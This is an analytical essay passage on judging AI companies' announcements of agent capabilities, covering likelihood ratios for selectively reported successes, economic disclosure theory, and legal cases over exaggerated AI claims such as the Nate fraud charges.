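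A better objection is that disclosure could delay publication. AGMAI calls for companies to release significant results as soon as possible, but also for formal proofs, which can take longer than the original work. As a compromise, it allows a company to publish without a formal proof if the company clearly states what it has and hasn't formalized. The same approach would work for most items on the list. A company could write "We did not record how often staff intervened" in a few seconds, and readers would know not to rely on the word "autonomous".

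A long list could also discourage engineers from sharing interesting experiments, so the evidence required should depend on the claim. An engineer who writes "our agent fixed this bug, and here are the fix and the test" has already supplied the two items required for that claim. One who announces that an agent fixed 40 bugs over a weekend with minimal supervision needs to supply most of the other eight as well.

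## How far an announcement should change a reader's mind

Most announcements leave out some of the items on that list, but readers still have to form an opinion. How much an announcement should change their minds depends on how much more probable it is if the agent is capable than if it isn't. Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio. Milgrom (1981) uses the same idea in *Good News and Bad News* to define good news about a product as an observation that becomes more probable as the product's quality rises.

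Suppose outsiders don't know whether an agent succeeds on 20% or 1% of tasks of some kind. The company names one task in advance, and the agent succeeds in a single attempt. This is 20 times as likely if the agent's success rate is 20% as it is if the rate is 1%, so the success multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by 20.

If the company instead makes 100 attempts, the better agent will almost certainly succeed at least once, but the weaker agent also has a 63% chance of doing so. If the company reports only that the agent has succeeded, that report is therefore only 1.6 times as likely with the better agent as with the weaker one.

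A reader turns the ratio into an opinion by multiplying it by the odds they started with. Someone who gave the better agent a 10% chance started with odds of 1 to 9. After the success on a single named attempt, the odds are 20 to 9, a 69% chance.

| Attempts behind the reported success | Chance of a success to report, 20% agent | Chance of a success to report, 1% agent | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the better agent, if it was 10% before |
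|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% | 14 | 60% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% | 5.4 | 38% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 300 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 10% |

The company can restore the lost information by publishing the full count. Seven successes in 100 attempts favor the better agent by about 3 to 1, while six favor the weaker one by about 8 to 1. One success in 100 favors the weaker agent by more than 70 million to one, because an agent with a 20% success rate would almost never do that badly. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, so the true ratio would be less extreme. Still, by hiding the failures, a company can make a success look like slight evidence for the better agent when the full count would be overwhelming evidence for the weaker one.

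Readers often don't know the number of attempts. If they think the company is equally likely to have made one attempt or 100, the ratio is 1.9, much closer to the 1.6 for 100 attempts than to the 20 for one. This is because a company with a weak agent would rarely have anything to announce after one attempt, so most announcements about weak agents come from companies that made 100.

Verifier mistakes also weaken the evidence. If the verifier has a 1% chance of accepting a failed attempt, the ratio for the single named attempt drops from 20 to about 10, because the weaker agent would then produce about as many false successes as real ones.

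The ratio also depends on which possibilities the reader compares. The calculations above are about how often the agent succeeds. If a reader doubts that the agent can do the task at all, one success confirmed by a reliable verifier is nearly conclusive evidence that it can, however many attempts it made.

### What silence implies

If a company doesn't publish the number of attempts, a suspicious reader may conclude that the number is embarrassing. Two economists worked out when that conclusion is justified. One of them, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose closed boxes each hold up to 100 apples. If a label reads "at least six apples", buyers should assume there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty.

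The same reasoning applies to success rates. A company whose agent succeeds 90% of the time would publish that figure, so a silent company's rate must be lower. The best of the silent companies would then gain by publishing too, and so on down, until only the worst have nothing to gain. The argument has four premises:

1. The company knows the figure.
2. It can prove the figure at almost no cost.
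3. It can't lie about it.
4. Readers know all of this and draw the right conclusion.

A missing figure is stronger evidence of a poor result when the company is likely to know the figure. A company usually knows how many problems it gave its agent, but it may not have recorded how often staff stepped in. Suppose half of all companies counted their attempts, and those that found a 20% success rate publish it while those that found 1% do not. Half of the companies with the better agent and all of those with the weaker one would then omit the figure, so an omission is twice as likely from a company with the weaker agent. If 90% had counted, it would be ten times as likely.

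Outsiders can't confirm a company's count without the logs or an assessor who has read them. Milgrom's model assumes that buyers can check a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Milgrom suggested studying the case where nobody can verify how much data the salesman has, but didn't explore it. Readers of AI announcements are usually in that position.

In one analysis, a salesman can show only a few of his results because buyers have limited time. He shows the best ones, and buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst result they saw. So if a company shows its ten best programs out of 100 and the tenth is mediocre, readers can infer that the other 90 are mediocre or worse. Readers who don't know there were 100 can't tell how many bad programs the company left out.

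Grossman points out that a seller can offer a warranty when proof costs too much. A company might charge $100 for each bug its agent tries to fix and pay the customer $200 whenever the fix fails. It would earn an average of $60 per bug if the agent succeeded 80% of the time, but lose $60 if it succeeded 20% of the time. Customers could therefore learn a lot from such an offer without seeing the agent's logs. Grossman assumes that the buyer can't influence whether the product fails, so the company and customer would need to agree beforehand on how to test the fixes. Otherwise the customer could reject good fixes to collect the money.

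Both economists assume that sellers can stay silent but can't make false statements, for instance because truth-in-advertising laws forbid it. We turn next to how well such laws work for AI.

Sellers in real markets disclose much less than the theory predicts. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on why. One reason is that buyers aren't suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which one player could reveal a true fact to another or withhold it. Players revealed good facts and withheld bad ones, and many recipients trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI announcements rarely get that feedback, because unreported failures seldom become public.

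Readers may also disagree about what counts as good news. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when a product has several qualities and buyers want different ones, the maker of a good product may prefer to say nothing even if disclosure is free. For example, a company might not advertise that its agent is slow and careful if half its customers care mainly about speed.

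A company's failure to say how many problems its AI agents attempted is usually a bad sign, but the success rate is rarely as low as the worst case. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science without disclosing how many other problems it had tried. A reader who assumed the worst would have put the success rate near zero. Two months later OpenAI published a count for a different and much larger batch, and the rate was 9.3%, which is high for open research problems.

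Leaving out a figure, such as the number of interventions, is a worse sign when the company has published that figure before. It has already shown that it keeps the count and can release it, so there are fewer innocent explanations. The same omission means much less from a small team that has never reported the number.

### Legal penalties for false claims

In the United States, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before advertising it. If a company advertises that its agent fixes 80% of bugs and only then tests the agent, it has broken this rule, even if the test confirms the figure. The company doesn't have to show the public its evidence, but customers can fairly ask for it, since it should already exist.

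The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, announced a set of cases over AI claims in September 2024. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen further cases in 2025. Many of them were over claims made to business customers, who get the same protection as consumers. The rule is easiest to apply to a product on sale, and its reach is less clear when a company publishes research by a model that nobody can buy.

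The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors. Several of its cases concern how much human help an AI system needed, which is also one of the hardest things for readers of an announcement to check. Holland & Knight (2025) describes a settlement with Presto Automation, which had claimed that its voice system eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders. The SEC alleged that the vast majority of orders had needed human intervention.

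Nate, a shopping app, is a more extreme case. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed purchases on any shopping site without human intervention, apart from certain "edge cases". In April 2025 prosecutors charged him with fraud. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*), the app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made them by hand. The indictment alleges that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and gave false reasons for doing so, such as that the data was a trade secret.

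Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) adds that Saniger claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%, and that Nate allegedly prioritized investors' orders so they would go smoothly. An investor who tried the app would therefore have seen it work. Neither the demonstration nor the success rate could show who was completing the purchases. Access to the dashboard would have shown this. Unlike a company that never counted, Nate already had the number there, so the refusal to share it was strong evidence.

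Saniger pleaded not guilty. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described his case as the first over AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement, and a conference was set for November 5. At that point, no court had ruled on the charges.

Enforcement was also slow. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) says the news site The Information questioned Nate's claims in June 2022. The company ran out of money and closed in 2023, and investors lost tens of millions of dollars. Prosecutors charged Saniger almost three years after the article. No regulator has yet checked the claim in a new announcement, so a reader who trusts it because the company could face penalties is relying on the company's fear of being caught.

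That fear is probably stronger for some documents than others. Under US law, people who buy shares in an offering such as Anthropic's can sue the company over a material misstatement or misleading omission in the final registration statement without proving intent to deceive. A figure in the filing therefore deserves more trust than the same figure in a blog post. If an impressive claim appears only in the post, the lawyers may have doubted it, or it may not matter to investors, since few people would buy or sell Anthropic's shares because of one protein experiment.

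A filing can still contain false claims. Kubient, an advertising technology company, said in its offering documents that its AI prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analyzed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

These cases all involve claims with little or no basis, and none depended on whether a company had published only its best ten results out of 1,000. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body, comes closer to addressing that kind of selection, because it objects to demonstrations that imply a level of performance the AI can't consistently deliver. But as Fleischaker notes, its decisions don't have the force of law.

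Legal liability for false statements makes an announcement stronger evidence, but it doesn't correct for unreported failures. If the threat of a lawsuit cuts the chance of falsely reporting a success from 1% to 0.1%, the likelihood ratio for a single named attempt rises from about 10 to about 18. If the company made 100 attempts and reports only that the agent has succeeded, the ratio is 1.6 even if every statement is true.

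### Advertising or evidence

Some readers think every announcement should be treated as advertising until someone independent confirms it. A new model costs its developer billions of dollars, and the announcement helps attract the customers and investors who pay for it. These readers can also point to figures that looked less impressive on closer inspection. In Anthropic's test of attacks on Firefox, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of its attempts, but nearly always by exploiting the same two bugs, which Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate fell to 4.4%. People who repeated only the 72% figure gave a misleading impression of the danger to an updated browser.

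Other readers reply that Anthropic published the 4.4% itself, which is unusual for an advertiser. They also point to claims that held up after many people had doubted them. After an OpenAI executive wrongly presented old solutions to Erdős problems as new in October 2025, some readers concluded that AI couldn't solve open problems at all. A year later, OpenAI released about 156 results on open problems with complete machine-checked proofs. Anyone can rerun the checks, and the company's motives don't affect the outcome. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from that release, which hardly changes the total.

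One critic dismissed Anthropic's April claim to have found thousands of serious software security flaws as a sales pitch, but by November outside firms had judged about 6,000 of its models' findings to be real. Doubts about severity held up better. Curl's maintainers classed 36 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent them in November as ordinary bugs.

Both sides choose their examples, so neither list shows how often announcements are accurate. To find out, someone could collect every announcement from one month before anyone knows which are accurate, split each into separate claims, and check them a year later. I expect claims that an agent did something at least once to be accurate much more often than claims about how often it succeeds or how little help it had.

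Companies have a motive to exaggerate, which matters only because it makes misleading announcements more likely. A reader who has already allowed for hidden failures and false successes shouldn't discount an announcement further because the company wants to make money, since that would count the same reason for doubt twice. The motive matters much more for a phrase like "minimal supervision", which the company can stretch to fit almost any amount of help, than for a formal proof that others have checked, where it barely matters.

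### Who pays for each mistake

Investors who believe too much of an announcement can lose their money, as Nate's did. Matthew Podolsky, the acting US attorney who announced the charges, said that this kind of deception also diverts money from legitimate startups and makes investors doubt real breakthroughs. If an employer replaces a team with an agent that doesn't work, the employees lose their jobs and the customers get worse service, even though neither group believed the announcement.

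The harm from believing too little is harder to see, and nobody is charged with fraud for causing it. A hospital that dismisses reports about AI-assisted hacking may leave its systems unpatched, which may harm its patients. A mathematician may spend a year on a problem that a model has already solved. A government that waits for definitive evidence loses time it could have used to prepare. Commentators usually lose very little by wrongly dismissing or promoting an announcement.

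It may seem that people with a lot to lose from trusting a company should believe it less. But the stakes should affect what they do, and the evidence should determine what they believe. Consider two people who both start with a 10% belief that an agent is the better kind:

- A hospital's security manager can spend $120,000 on precautions. If the agent is the better kind and attackers get it, the precautions will save $1 million. They are worth buying if the manager's belief is above 12%.
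- An employer is thinking of replacing a team with the agent. This would save $200,000 if the agent is the better kind and cost $800,000 if it isn't, so it makes sense only above 80%.

If a company made 100 attempts and reports only that the agent succeeded at least once, both beliefs rise to 15%, which is enough for the manager to buy the precautions. A success on a single attempt named in advance raises them to 69%, but the employer should still keep the team.
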